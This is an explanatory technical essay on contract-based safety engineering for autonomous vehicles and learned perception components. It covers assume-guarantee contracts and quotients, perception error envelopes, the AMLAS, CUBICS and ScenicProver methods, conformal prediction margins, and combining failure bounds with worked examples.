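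They then add a simple timer. If no command has arrived 9 milliseconds after the pedal signal, the timer triggers the emergency brake within 1 millisecond, so the 10-millisecond limit holds however slow the ordinary software is. The timer's own contract is strong and lists no assumptions, which is hard to accept literally, since even a timer needs power and a working clock. The contract for the whole braking system does assume that the timer and the emergency brake are sufficiently independent of the normal equipment. The safety argument therefore depends less on the timing of complicated software and more on the independence of a simple device, which is usually easier to argue for.

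### Components that assume each other's guarantees

Discharging assumptions becomes dangerous when the reasoning is circular. Suppose perception guarantees its range only if the car stays below 20 m/s, because images blur at higher speeds, and a speed controller guarantees to keep the car below 20 m/s only if perception works. An engineer might use each component's guarantee to discharge the other's assumption and conclude that both guarantees hold. But the car could be travelling at 30 m/s while perception misses vehicles. Both assumptions would then be false, so neither component would have broken its contract.

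The composition formula avoids this mistake. Write p for "the speed is below 20 m/s" and q for "perception works". The contracts are (p, q) and (q, p), and their saturated guarantees together require p and q to be either both true or both false. The combined assumption is p ∪ q, meaning that at least one of them holds. Both statements are about the car's own components, so nothing outside the car can ensure that. The leftover assumption therefore shows the engineer that the argument has a gap.

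An argument over time can often resolve the circular dependence between two components' guarantees. The car starts at rest, so its speed is initially within the limit. The engineers then need to prove that perception works at each moment if the speed has stayed within the limit up to that moment, and that the controller keeps the speed within the limit at the next moment if perception has worked so far. Each guarantee then relies only on what has already been shown.

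Benveniste and colleagues describe circular reasoning as the main issue in early research on verifying systems with such contracts. Incer and colleagues took a cautious approach with Pacti, which reports an error if two components drive each other's inputs and their assumptions depend on those inputs. The check prevents false proofs, but it also rejects sound designs that contain feedback, which occurs almost everywhere in a car.

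### Calculating the contract of a missing component

An integrator often has most of a system already and needs a contract for the part that is missing. The quotient supplies it. If the system needs the contract (A, G) and the existing parts have (A′, G′), the missing part needs

(A ∩ G′, (G ∩ A′) ∪ ¬(A ∩ G′))

Under the quotient contract, the missing part may assume what the system assumes and what the existing parts guarantee. It must achieve the system's guarantee and keep the existing parts' assumptions true. The quotient is the least demanding contract that works, since every other adequate contract for the missing part refines it. The 2015 slides stated that no quotient exists for contracts of this kind, but Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Seshia later reported a proof of the formula above in *Decomposing Specifications Using the Quotient of Assume Guarantee Contracts*.

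Suppose the carmaker has its perception system and still has to buy brakes. At 20 m/s, the car travels 10 of its 50 metres before the brakes act, so the brakes must decelerate it at 5 m/s² or more to stop it in the remaining 40. Brakes that deliver 8 m/s² exceed this requirement, while brakes that deliver 4 m/s² fail it. The quotient also includes perception's assumptions. If the camera works only when the car's nose is nearly level, the brakes must not make the nose dip too far, even though a brake specification would not normally mention the camera.

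Some quotients specify components that are impossible to build. If the car has to work in rain and perception assumes clear air, the formula requires the brakes to keep the air clear. The algebra only compares sets of behaviours and contains no information about what a component can influence. The carmaker can at least conclude from such an absurd result that no choice of brakes will solve the problem.

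Damera, Matheu and Baras (2026), in *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering*, tested the quotient on a simulated warehouse robot. The robot had to drive 12 metres to a dock while staying at least 0.40 metres from a worker who crossed its path. Every component existed except the controller that sets speed and turning, and the others had assumptions about it. For instance, perception was accurate only if the robot turned no faster than 0.8 radians per second while a person was in view.

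The quotient could not be used directly because it refers to the true distance to the worker, while the controller receives only reports that may be 0.40 seconds old and may overstate the distance by 0.30 metres. The researchers therefore strengthened it to require a reported distance of at least 0.74 metres, plus allowances for how far the robot and the worker may have moved.

They compared this requirement with one that described only the mission and treated the other components as perfect. Of 384 possible designs, the derived requirement admitted 12, all of them safe even when the other components performed as badly as their contracts allowed. The mission-only requirement admitted 112, of which 88 were unsafe under those conditions.

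Ordinary testing did not reveal the difference. A language model chose designs from the list, and one of its unsafe choices completed all 30 standard runs without a violation. The researchers then searched for conditions in which the other components were near the limits of their contracts. Under those conditions, the same design came too close to the worker in 6 of 22 runs, once to within 0.14 metres. Another controller turned the robot too fast for the positioning system before stopping. It passed every mission-only test, yet in all nine of its simulated runs the robot halted 0.26 metres from the dock and reported that it had arrived.

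The strengthening made the requirement stricter than necessary. In a smaller comparison of 288 designs, 24 were safe. The quotient admitted exactly those 24, while the strengthened version admitted only 12 of them. When the researchers allowed perception reports to be 0.80 seconds old, 12 designs were still safe, but the strengthened version admitted none of them.

The experiment also leaves some doubt about how much the algebra contributed. In a third condition, the language model received the same facts in ordinary words, including the turning limits, and also chose a safe design. That was a single choice, but it suggests that much of the benefit comes from telling designers what the neighbouring components assume, in whatever form. Calculating the requirement has the advantage that it updates automatically when a neighbour's contract changes.

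### Assumptions nobody wrote down

All of these methods work only on stated assumptions. On the wet road, the refinement check exposed the problem because the braking contract mentioned dry grip. Suppose the brake firm had tested only on a dry track and never thought to mention grip. Its contract would state that the car stops in time whenever the report arrives at 35 metres. The combined contract would pass the check against the car's contract, but the car would still hit the vehicle ahead on a wet road. Strictly, the brakes would not implement their contract, but no test on a dry track could show it.

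Benveniste and colleagues report that manufacturers and suppliers repeatedly have to redesign parts late because the descriptions of the conditions of use are incomplete. These descriptions omit information such as failure modes, failure rates and interference through shared resources. Tests of a single component tend to miss the same things. Damera and colleagues point out that engineers usually replace the neighbouring components with ideal stand-ins, which have no assumptions for the new component to violate.

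Sljivo and colleagues consider contracts "inevitably incomplete" unless engineers have a reference to check them against. Their reference is a fault tree, which traces a dangerous event back to the combinations of causes that could produce it. For each guarantee, engineers find the failure it is meant to prevent and check that the contract's assumptions cover every cause below that failure in the tree. In the braking car's tree, "the car slows too little" might have worn pads and low grip beneath it. A contract with an assumption about the pads but none about grip would fail the check.

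The contract can match the tree perfectly and still be incomplete, for example if the analysts thought of rain but not of wet leaves or spilled diesel. In the aircraft example, the fault tree did not include the processor and compiler, so the researchers had to add them from other knowledge. They cite the Ariane 5 failure as a case that an analysis of causes can miss. The rocket needed the reused program only before lift-off, but the program kept running in flight and caused an error that restarted the processor.

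A supplier also cannot protect itself by listing every condition of its tests as an assumption. A contract that assumed the same tarmac, temperature and tyres as the test track would be very hard to falsify, but no carmaker could use it. Someone has to judge which conditions matter, and physics is a good guide for brakes. The camera firm has no comparable theory of its network. Its engineers can list the weather and lighting in their training images, but the network may also depend on regularities in those images that nobody at the firm has noticed.

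## What a machine-learning component can guarantee

A brake manufacturer can guarantee a deceleration that a track test can measure. No one knows how to define "detects every pedestrian" precisely enough to check whether a network does it. The maker of a learned component can instead guarantee limits on how often, or by how much, the component errs in stated conditions. These guarantees come from samples, so they depend on how closely the samples resemble the roads where the car will drive.

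### Why "detect every pedestrian" is not a specification

A conventional function's specification defines the correct output for every input. The braking car's median program takes three numbers and returns the middle one, and an engineer can prove that it always does. A high-definition camera frame is also a set of numbers, about six million of them. A specification for pedestrian detection would have to define which grids of numbers show a pedestrian.

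Breaking the concept of a pedestrian into parts does not make it easier to define. An engineer could describe a pedestrian as something with a head, a torso, arms and legs, but as *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) points out, "leg" is as hard to define in terms of pixels as "pedestrian". Even the everyday meaning is uncertain. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) starts from a dictionary definition, "a person going on foot", which would leave out somebody in a wheelchair.

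ISO 26262, the car industry's main standard for the safety of electronic systems, implicitly assumes that engineers have specified all functionality, according to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021). *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) recommended relaxing that requirement for perception, which it said might be "inherently unspecifiable".

In practice, the training images take the place of the missing definition. They are incomplete, because no collection can contain every pedestrian in every pose and light. The White Paper concludes that the dataset is part of the system's specification. If so, a camera firm that keeps its images secret is withholding part of the specification from the carmaker.

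Engineers can still specify some properties exactly. They can require that no detected pedestrian be taller than nine feet, which filters out some false detections. They can also require robustness, meaning that tiny changes to an image leave the output unchanged. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) points out that robustness has a precise mathematical form, while the requirement to detect everything that matters to driving and nothing else does not. Robustness alone proves little about safety, because a network that misses a pedestrian in an image and in every slightly altered copy still satisfies it.

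### From a hazard to numbers that developers can test

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method from the University of York for building the safety case for a learned component. Its six stages cover the component's role in the system and its requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the method with a network that detects stop signs.

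The analysis starts with the vehicle. Engineers decide how many missed stop signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable and estimate how many signs the car will pass. They then allow for the many video frames in which each sign appears and for the distance the car needs to stop comfortably. In the example, this leads to three requirements for the detector:

- It finds a stop sign on the car's path, in its correct location, in 95% of the frames where the sign is within 80 metres.
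- It reports a sign that does not exist in fewer than 1% of frames.
- It places each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

A developer cannot train a network directly on requirements stated in metres and miles, so the next stage translates these requirements into a standard score, mean average precision. It combines missed signs, false detections and how well the network's boxes overlap the real signs. The example requires a score of at least 0.90 across specified levels of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign. Each feature has three or four levels, which gives 1,728 combinations, and the data must include images of every viable one.

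Translating the three requirements into a single score loses information. A detector with very few false alarms might score 0.90 while missing signs in more than 5% of frames. Paterson and colleagues therefore require developers to show that a component that achieves the required score also meets the three original requirements, and they list the choice of precise metrics among the method's open questions.

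The 95% figure is also a poor guide to how often the car misses a sign altogether, because a branch that hides a sign in one frame usually hides it in the next. The network would therefore miss ten frames in a row far more often than if errors in different frames were independent, when it would happen about once in ten trillion times.

Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues address such runs of errors in *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (2025). Their car keeps to the centre of a highway lane, using a network that finds lane markings in camera images. The top requirement is that the probability of the car leaving its safe area must be below 10⁻⁸ per hour. From this they derive the requirement that perception as a whole must not misjudge the car's sideways position by more than 0.66 metres for more than 143 consecutive frames, with a failure probability of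 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour.

One template for a component requirement specifies the context, the metric, the threshold, the number of frames, the permitted failure probability and the confidence in the whole statement. The same work requires the network to detect more than 91% of real markings (recall), and more than 99.5% of the markings the network reports must be real (precision).

The hourly target is less closely linked to the network's overall accuracy than it appears from these figures. To allow for errors that persist from frame to frame, Shahbeigi and colleagues use a model in which the risk grows by a factor of 1.05 per frame. Under this model, errors can occur in at most 2.7% of frames, so accuracy must be at least 0.973. They then set the required accuracy at 0.889, citing safeguards elsewhere in the system and offline validation results. That allows about four times as many errors,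 and an assessor would want a separate argument that the safeguards compensate for the increase.

A probability is not useful for describing a failure that happens every time under the same conditions, such as when a particular pattern of road repairs always fools the network. Shahbeigi and colleagues want developers to eliminate such failures and to go back through the safety process whenever they find a reproducible one during validation. Their method for finding these failures divides the operational design domain (ODD) into partial domains, starting with a simple one such as a sunny highway and adding conditions until the partial domains together cover everything relevant to the network.

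### An error envelope around the network

A controller needs a bound on the error in a distance estimate, which accuracy scores do not provide. A perception contract specifies this bound as an error envelope. For each true state of the system, such as a true distance of 40 metres, the envelope contains the outputs that the network may produce.

The contract has two conditions. Conformance requires the network's output to lie inside the envelope for every state and environment in a stated range. Correctness requires the whole system to stay safe whichever value in the envelope the controller receives. If both hold, the real system is safe in that range, without anyone having to define a vehicle in terms of pixels.

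Suppose the braking car relied on its camera alone. At 20 m/s on a dry road, it needs 35 metres to stop. If the controller orders full braking when the reported distance to a stationary vehicle falls to 40 metres, the camera can overestimate that distance by at most 5 metres without causing a collision. An envelope that allowed errors of 8 metres would cover more of the network's outputs, but it would include cases where the car starts braking only 32 metres from the vehicle and hits it.

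The choice of envelope is a compromise between precision and simplicity. *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021) explains that an envelope containing only the network's actual output is exact but no easier to analyse than the network. An envelope containing every possible output is easy to understand but useless for proving safety.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, build envelopes from data. They sample states and environments, run the real perception software and record its outputs. One regression estimates the centre of the envelope for each state, and a second estimates how wide it must be to contain a chosen share of the outputs. If a share p̂ of n independent samples lies inside, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true share p satisfies

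p ≥ p̂ − √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

For a gap of one percentage point and δ = 0.1%, this takes about 34,500 samples.

The algorithm calculates every position the system could reach if its perception returned values anywhere in the envelope. If some positions are unsafe, the algorithm divides the starting positions into smaller groups and removes the environments where perception does worst. It repeats this until it proves safety or finds a counterexample.

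Li and colleagues applied the method to a simulated aircraft that used a camera to land, starting 2.3 kilometres from the touchdown point. They varied the ambient light and the angle of the sun. After 12 rounds of refinement, the algorithm found a set of lighting conditions whose safe envelope contained 92.4% of the sampled outputs. All 30 test landings inside this set met the safety requirement, while 8 of the 10 outside it did not.

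The safe set had an irregular shape. In some conditions with nearly normal ambient light, perception failed because sun glare hid runway features, but sunlight from the same angles helped perception when ambient light was low. An ODD with separate limits for brightness and sun angle would either include the unsafe combinations or exclude the safe ones.

The proof of safety assumes full conformance, but the researchers required only 90% in the landing study and 70% in a second study with a racing drone. One of the 30 test landings left the region calculated to contain it, although it stayed safe. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the sampling formula also holds only while states and environments occur as often as they did in the samples.

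### Correcting perception while the car drives

A perception contract specifies which outputs a perception component can produce for each true state. A moving car has the output and needs to infer the state, so *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) reverses the contract. Its software lists the true states that could have produced the network's output, picks the riskiest one from which the car can still stay safe, and gives that state to the controller. For example, if the network estimates that the vehicle ahead is 40 metres away but the chosen state puts it at 34 metres, the car acts as if the distance is 34 metres.

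Miao and colleagues learned the reversed contract from 5,000 pairs of true states and network outputs, collected over three hours in the CARLA simulator. They used a Bayesian neural network, which gives a range of possible answers instead of one. On data not used in training, the true state lay within that range 91.2% of the time.

The test car followed another vehicle and kept to its lane in 54 scenarios, which combined three road layouts, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers. It was safe in all 54 when it received the true state. With the learned perception it was safe in nine, all under clear skies, and in the other 45 it left its lane or hit the vehicle ahead. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe (73%). In those 33, the car took on average 2.8% longer than with perfect perception, so it had not become safe by driving very slowly or stopping.

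In the logs of the 12 remaining scenarios, the true state sometimes fell outside the learned range, which breaks the assumption behind the safety proof. Nine of the 12 failures involved the same steering controller and none involved the simplest one, although all three controllers drove the same roads in the same weather with the same perception software. The controller influences the car's positions, and therefore which images the network has to interpret. A camera firm that measures conformance with one carmaker's controller cannot assume the figure holds with another's.

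### Deriving the guarantee that perception must give

The integrator can also start from the other end and use the quotient to work out what perception has to guarantee. Deglurkar, Shen and colleagues, in *System-Level Analysis of Module Uncertainty Quantification in the Autonomy Pipeline* (2024), develop a version for probabilities. Let z be the type of situation and l a summary of the upstream module's error and stated uncertainty. The system's chance of a bad outcome stays below a limit α if

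Σ P(bad outcome | l, z) · P(l | z) · P(z) < α

where the sum covers all values of l and z. The integrator measures the first factor by running the planner and controller with various upstream errors, and estimates the last from data on how often each situation occurs. The inequality then limits the middle factor, which describes how often the upstream module may make each kind of error.

Suppose a car is allowed to brake late in at most 0.3% of encounters. Tests show that it brakes late in 0.1% of encounters when the distance estimate is accurate and in 5% when it is not. To meet the requirement, the estimate can be inaccurate in at most about 4% of encounters. If a more cautious controller brakes late in only 1% of the encounters with an inaccurate estimate, the estimate can be inaccurate in up to about 22%. The camera's contract therefore depends on which controller the carmaker buys.

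Deglurkar and colleagues found the same dependence in a system that warns pilots about vehicles on the runway. A camera detector gives each detection a confidence score, and a tracker combines the scores over time. Misleading scores made the simplest tracker perform much worse, but they had less effect on two trackers that used several recent scores. A less reliable detector would therefore be acceptable with those two trackers.

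In an analysis of a driving system with 12,452 data points from Boston and Singapore, one planner kept further from another road user when the prediction of that road user's movements was uncertain. Greater stated uncertainty made its plans safer when measured by distance, but worse on an overall measure that included staying in lane and reaching the goal. The integrator therefore has to choose what counts as a bad outcome before deriving any requirement for the prediction module.

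The method derives its limits from counts in a dataset, so they are approximate. Deglurkar and colleagues leave it to the designer to obtain good estimates and do not yet add a margin for sampling error. A change in the weather also changes P(z), so the contract that perception must meet can become stricter even if the car does not change.

### The same network in different weather

Changes in the weather affect the guarantee that perception delivers, too. Suppose a camera network fails in 0.1% of encounters in clear weather and 2% in rain. If rain fills 5% of the car's operation, the overall failure rate is

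0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 2% = 0.195%

If the car moves to a wetter region where rain fills 20% of its operation, the rate becomes

0.80 × 0.1% + 0.20 × 2% = 0.48%

The component is unchanged and performs as well as before in each kind of weather, but overall it now fails about two and a half times as often. A contract guaranteeing a failure rate below 0.3% would hold in the first region but not in the second, because the failure rate stays below that limit only if it rains for less than about 10.5% of operating time.

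A more useful contract would state the two rates separately and let the carmaker, who knows where the car will drive, estimate the share of rain. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) develops this idea into a method for learned components. It divides the ODD into situations, each a combination of conditions. For example, rain or no rain, high or low wind, and day or night give eight situations. The component gets a separate guarantee for each situation, assuming its failure rate is roughly constant within that situation.

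### How CUBICS records evidence

Two situations can have the same measured success rate and very different amounts of evidence. Herd and colleagues keep track of both with subjective logic, a way of calculating with probabilities that represents missing evidence explicitly. An opinion about a claim divides a total of 1 among belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u. It also includes a base rate a, the probability one would assume without any evidence. After r successes and s failures,

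b = r / (r + s + W)

d = s / (r + s + W)

u = W / (r + s + W)

W sets how much evidence it takes to reduce the uncertainty, and is 2 for a claim that is either true or false. The expected probability of success is

E = b + a·u

With no evidence, u is 1 and E equals the base rate. As results accumulate, u shrinks and E approaches the measured success rate.

When a car's situation is uncertain, as in light drizzle, CUBICS splits each result among the possible situations. If the car assigns a probability of 80% to rain and 20% to dry weather, a failure adds 0.8 to the failure count for rain and 0.2 to the count for dry weather.

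CUBICS combines the opinions for each situation into one figure for the component, weighting each opinion by how often its situation is believed to occur. This is the same calculation as in the rain example, except that the result also includes the uncertainty. Engineers who take the component to a wetter region can change the weights and keep the evidence for each situation.

### What CUBICS found in tests

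Herd and colleagues first simulated 5,000 operating cycles in eight situations with known failure rates. The method began with almost no evidence, and its estimates converged on the true rates, though they remained more uncertain for the rarer situations. The simulation always identified the situation correctly, so this experiment did not test how the method splits results between situations.

They then trained an object detector, YOLOv12-Large, on BDD100K, a collection of 100,000 driving images labeled by weather and time of day. They counted how many of the people in the 10,000 validation images the detector found.

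| Situation | People found | People missed | Expected detection rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.083 |

The pooled figure looks precise, but it doesn't show the poor result in fog. Combining the results from the separate situations also gives 65.3%, but with about 21 times the uncertainty. For bicycles, cars and trucks, the factor was between 15 and 25. The carmaker could respond to the fog result by excluding fog at dawn and dusk from the ODD or by collecting more images of it.

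These rates give equal weight to a distant, half-hidden person and a nearby one in full view, so none of them is the chance that a car will notice somebody in its path. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that missing the nearby person matters more.

When evidence is scarce, the expected detection rate depends on the assumed base rate. Raising the base rate from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the expected rate in fog at dawn or dusk from 21.7% to 28.3%, but hardly changed it on clear days. The validation images contained only one truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it. The expected rate for that situation was still 33%, which came entirely from the base rate. An assessor should therefore always read the expected rate together with its uncertainty, which was 0.67 in this case.

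Mislabeling the conditions can do more damage. The paper deliberately counts part of the clear-day evidence as evidence from snowy nights or foggy dawns, and concludes that such errors mainly make the situations look alike, without causing overconfidence. But by its own formulas, even a slightly unreliable weather sensor could cause overconfidence about rare situations. If 1% of the clear-day results were recorded as fog at dawn or dusk, the expected detection rate for those conditions would rise from 25% to about 51%, and the uncertainty would fall from 0.083 to 0.03.

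The number of situations also grows quickly with the number of conditions. Ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 situations, and many would have little or no evidence. CUBICS never discounts old results, so a network that gets worse over time may keep a good record for too long. The method also has no entry for a situation that nobody included, such as a street full of electric scooters. Herd and colleagues tested only single components and left combining several components' contracts to future work.

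### Margins from conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns past errors into a margin for the next prediction, without a theory of how the network works. Suppose the camera firm takes 99 new images with known distances, runs the network on them and sorts the errors by size. For 90% coverage, it takes the 90th smallest error as its margin. If that error is 3 metres, the next estimate will be within 3 metres of the truth with at least 90% probability.

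In general, with K calibration errors and a permitted failure probability δ, the margin C is the quantile of those errors at the level

(1 + 1/K)(1 − δ)

The factor 1 + 1/K corrects for the limited number of examples. The method works for both good and poor networks, but the margins will be wider for poor ones.

The guarantee requires the calibration errors and the new error to be exchangeable. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines this to mean that their joint distribution stays the same when their order changes. In practice, the new case must not differ systematically from the earlier ones. If all 99 images show dry roads and the car is now driving in rain, the guarantee no longer applies.

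Even with exchangeable data, the 90% coverage is an average over conditions and over possible calibration sets. Suppose the margin covers 94% of errors on dry roads and only 14% in rain. If rain makes up 5% of both the calibration images and the driving, overall coverage is 90%. If rain rises to 20% of the driving, coverage falls to 78%. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* makes the stronger assumption that all the errors are independent and come from the same distribution, which allows a statement about the particular calibration set that a firm has collected.

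Robust versions of the method tolerate a limited shift in distribution. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) describes one that assumes the new distribution lies within a stated statistical distance of the calibration distribution and widens the margins to cover every distribution within that distance. If the assumption is true, the promised coverage holds again, but the wider margins make the system behave more cautiously.

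The distance is hard to choose. Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, say that it cannot be known without prior knowledge of the shift. They reduce the distance the margin has to cover by using something the car can observe, such as traffic density. A generative model produces artificial prediction errors for the observed value, and the planner calibrates its margins on those. The researchers use a small amount of test data to estimate the difference between the artificial errors and real ones, and add a margin to cover it.

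The approach was tested on a simulated car that had to avoid two moving obstacles in a two-lane corridor, with a coverage target of 90%. The ten test environments differed increasingly from the original one, and the generative model had trained on five of them. When the car planned its whole route at the start, safety margins from the original data led to frequent violations, and margins from artificial data without the additional allowance led to some. Replanning at every step reduced collisions even where coverage was poor. In all ten environments, margins with the additional allowance met the coverage target, and the car was almost always safe.

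Four of the five new environments lay between ones the model had already seen, and the fifth was only one step outside that range. Rahaman and colleagues estimate the shift for an unfamiliar value of the observed quantity from its nearest known neighbours, but a city unlike any in the data has no such neighbours. Their safety proof also requires the planner to find a path that avoids all the widened margins at every step. Such a path may not exist in dense traffic, and the car would then need a fallback that the conformal guarantee does not provide.

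## Combining component guarantees into a system guarantee

The evidence that the braking car is safe includes proofs, simulation tests and suppliers' specifications, which together have to support one claim about the whole car.

A proof covers every case, but only within a model. Farrell and colleagues describe such models as abstractions of selected characteristics of a system. A proof about the braking logic does not rule out a loose cable, for example, so engineers also test the implementation. Tests run the actual software, but only in some situations, and errors in a simulator can affect the results of tests run in it. A component supplier's specification may summarise far more testing than the carmaker could afford, but the carmaker has to trust it unless the supplier discloses the evidence.

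Blohm, Herber and Remke describe a similar trade-off between worst-case proofs and statistical analysis in *Combining Quantitative and Qualitative Analysis for Safe and Resilient Intelligent Hybrid Systems*. Worst-case proofs usually ignore how often events occur, so their results are overly pessimistic. Statistical analysis uses that information but may guarantee nothing about some scenarios. *IDDMBSE* (2026) proposes keeping proofs, simulation statistics and runtime checks in one shared model so a safety case can cite them all. The carmaker must still work out how strong a claim they jointly support.

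### Adding up failure bounds

Suppose that, in a randomly chosen encounter, the distance estimate breaks its guarantee with a probability of at most 0.001, and the controller and the brakes break theirs with a probability of at most 0.0001 each. Contract composition shows that the car can fail only if at least one of these guarantees does. The car's failure probability is then at most

0.001 + 0.0001 + 0.0001 = 0.0012

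This rule is called the union bound, and it holds however the failures are related. If two components fail in the same encounter, the sum counts that encounter twice, so it can overstate the risk but never understate it. Assuming independence would barely lower the result here, since 1 − 0.999 × 0.9999 × 0.9999 is also about 0.0012. The difference grows when a system has many unreliable parts. For 20 components that each fail in up to 5% of encounters, the union bound is 100%, which is useless, while assuming independence would give 64%.

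The three bounds are estimates. If the carmaker has 99% confidence in a bound, the method that produced it would give a correct bound at least 99% of the time. The chance that at least one of the three bounds is wrong is at most 3%, so the carmaker has at least 97% confidence in all three together. If the pieces of evidence are independent, the carmaker can multiply the confidences instead, which gives 97.03%.

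The 0.0012 is an upper bound on how often the car fails, and the 3% is an upper bound on the risk that this figure is too low. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a proposal for more rigorous safety cases, allows a claim to include both kinds of number, as a probability held with a stated confidence. It also allows absolute claims, such as "there are no deadlocks".

Assessors can also add up doubts that don't come from sampling. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) discusses such a "sum of doubts" method, which is simple but relatively pessimistic. It recommends the method for conservative estimates in small arguments whose parts already deserve high confidence.

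### How ScenicProver builds a system claim

Vin and colleagues built these rules into ScenicProver. The user describes the environment in Scenic, a programming language for random scenes, specifying details such as how often it rains and how wide the vehicle ahead is. A simulator then runs each scene forward in small time steps, with the surroundings responding to what the system does. The record of one run is called a trace. Every probability the tool reports refers to traces drawn from this environment model.

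Each component has an interface with four lists:

- inputs from other components
- outputs to other components
- sensor values from the environment
- actions on the environment

The component may be readable code or a black box, but it can affect the simulated world only through this interface. Its contract consists of formulas about how values change over time. For instance, the controller's contract requires full braking in every time step when the reported distance is at or below the threshold. As in saturated form, a trace also satisfies a contract if it violates the contract's assumption.

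For each contract, the tool needs a lower limit on the probability that a trace satisfies it, and a confidence in that limit. It accepts three sources:

- **Testing.** The tool runs a fixed number of random simulations, counts the successes and applies the Clopper–Pearson formula, an exact method for bounding a success rate from a sample.
- **Proof.** The user supplies a proof in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step. A valid proof gives a probability of 1.
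- **Assumption.** The user enters a probability and a confidence, based for example on a supplier's specification or on outside tests.

ScenicProver combines contracts using Pacti, the contract tool described earlier. If two contracts hold with probabilities of at least p₁ and p₂, then by the union bound both hold with a probability of at least p₁ + p₂ − 1. The tool multiplies the two confidences, assuming that the pieces of evidence are independent. If Pacti cannot show that the combined contract refines the one the user wants, the user can prove the refinement in Lean.

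Vin and colleagues also introduce an operation called weak merge, for two contracts that cover the same component under different conditions. If the first holds with probability p₁ when condition A is true, and the second with probability p₂ when A is false, the merged contract holds with probability

p₁ · P(A) + p₂ · (1 − P(A))

If a proof covers all sunny scenes, the tool can count them as successes and simulate only the rest. This saves time only if the tool can identify which contract applies from the start of a scene, so the saving would be lost if rain began halfway through.

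Finally, ScenicProver generates an assurance case, a text outline that traces the system claim through each combination step to the proofs, assumptions and test counts. An assessor can see which parts of the claim depend on an untested specification.

### Emergency braking and a drone

In the first case study, the car drives at up to 5.4 m/s (19 km/h) and must stay more than 5 metres behind the vehicle ahead. Perception has to report the distance to within 0.1 metres throughout each run. Vin and colleagues proved the controller's contract assuming, with 99.9% confidence, that full braking slows the car by the stated amount in at least 99% of cases.

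The radar's guarantee applies when the vehicle ahead is at least 1.8 metres wide, and the laser sensor's guarantee applies in two of the simulated weather types. When both apply, a proof about the median program shows that the distance estimate is accurate. Both guarantees apply in about 35% of scenes, so the tool could use its eight hours of simulation on the other 65%.

The second case study is a drone that flies along a wall in the wind. It has to stay more than 1 metre from the wall and the ground, and move closer to either when it is too far away. One sensor uses satellite positioning and needs good reception. The other tracks ground features with a camera and needs wind of no more than 6 m/s. The researchers assumed that each sensor's error is at most 0.3 metres under these conditions, and they made a similar assumption about how accurately the drone follows commands in moderate wind.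 All the conditions hold in 53% of scenes.

| | Braking, without sensor guarantees | Braking, with sensor guarantees | Drone, tested as a whole | Drone, with component guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation time | 8 hours | 8 hours | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| Valid simulation runs | 3,594 | 3,643 | 1,752 | 1,738 |
| Runs that broke the tested contract | 220 | 197 | 0 | 0 |
| Scenes counted as successes without simulation | 0 | 1,876 | 0 | 1,980 |
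| Lower limit on the system's success rate | 91.55% | 94.59% | 99.61% | 99.81% |
| Confidence | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

For the braking car, the sensor guarantees imply that perception succeeds in at least 95.59% of scenes. By the union bound, subtracting 1 percentage point for the brakes leaves a system guarantee of 94.59%. Vin and colleagues report that this analysis gave a stronger result after 15 minutes than the other analysis did after eight hours.

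The paper describes the weaker result as testing the system as a monolith, but the generated assurance case shows that the tool tested only perception in that analysis, then added the same controller proof and the same assumption about the brakes. It counted every run with a distance error above 0.1 metres as a failure, even if the car kept its distance. Testing the whole car directly might have given a higher figure than either analysis.

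The test counts also cast doubt on the size of the improvement. Without the sensor guarantees, perception failed in 6.1% of runs. With them, it failed in 5.4% of the runs outside the guaranteed conditions. If it never failed inside those conditions, the failure rate over all scenes should be about 3.6%. Both analyses drew scenes from the same environment model, so their overall rates should match, but the gap between 6.1% and 3.6% is too large to be chance. A likely explanation is that the simulated radar or laser sensor sometimes exceeded its error limit in conditions where the analysis assumed it never would. If so, part of the improvement comes from skipping scenes in which perception would have failed.

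The drone study has a fairer baseline because the tool did test the complete drone. Neither analysis found a failure, so the whole gain from using component guarantees comes from testing more scenes. The analysis with component guarantees reached 99.64% after four hours, more than whole-system testing reached in eight.

This roughly halves the testing, but demonstrating very small failure rates is still impractical. Showing a failure rate below one in a million with 99.9% confidence would take some 6.9 million whole-system runs without a failure. At the same speed of about 16 seconds per run, that would take 3.6 years on the same equipment. Counting 53% of the scenes as successes would reduce that to about 1.7 years.

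Both studies are simplified, and their figures apply only to the simulators. The braking car's camera is modeled as the true distance plus a little random noise, so no neural network ran in that study. The proofs may be the easiest part to scale up. The researchers wrote the braking car's proofs by hand, which took significant time, but the AI tool Claude Code wrote the drone's in a few minutes. ScenicProver generates the statements to prove and Lean checks the proofs, so a mistake by the AI tool could not cause a false statement to be accepted.

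The figures also depend on how often each condition occurs in the environment model. Suppose the braking car moves to a region where only 10% of scenes meet both sensors' conditions. If perception still succeeds in at least 93.34% of the other scenes, as it did in the tests, its overall limit falls to about 94.0% and the car's falls to about 93.0%. The carmaker can calculate this without new simulations, but only if the mix of conditions within the other 90% of scenes stays the same.

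### Redundant sensors in the same fog

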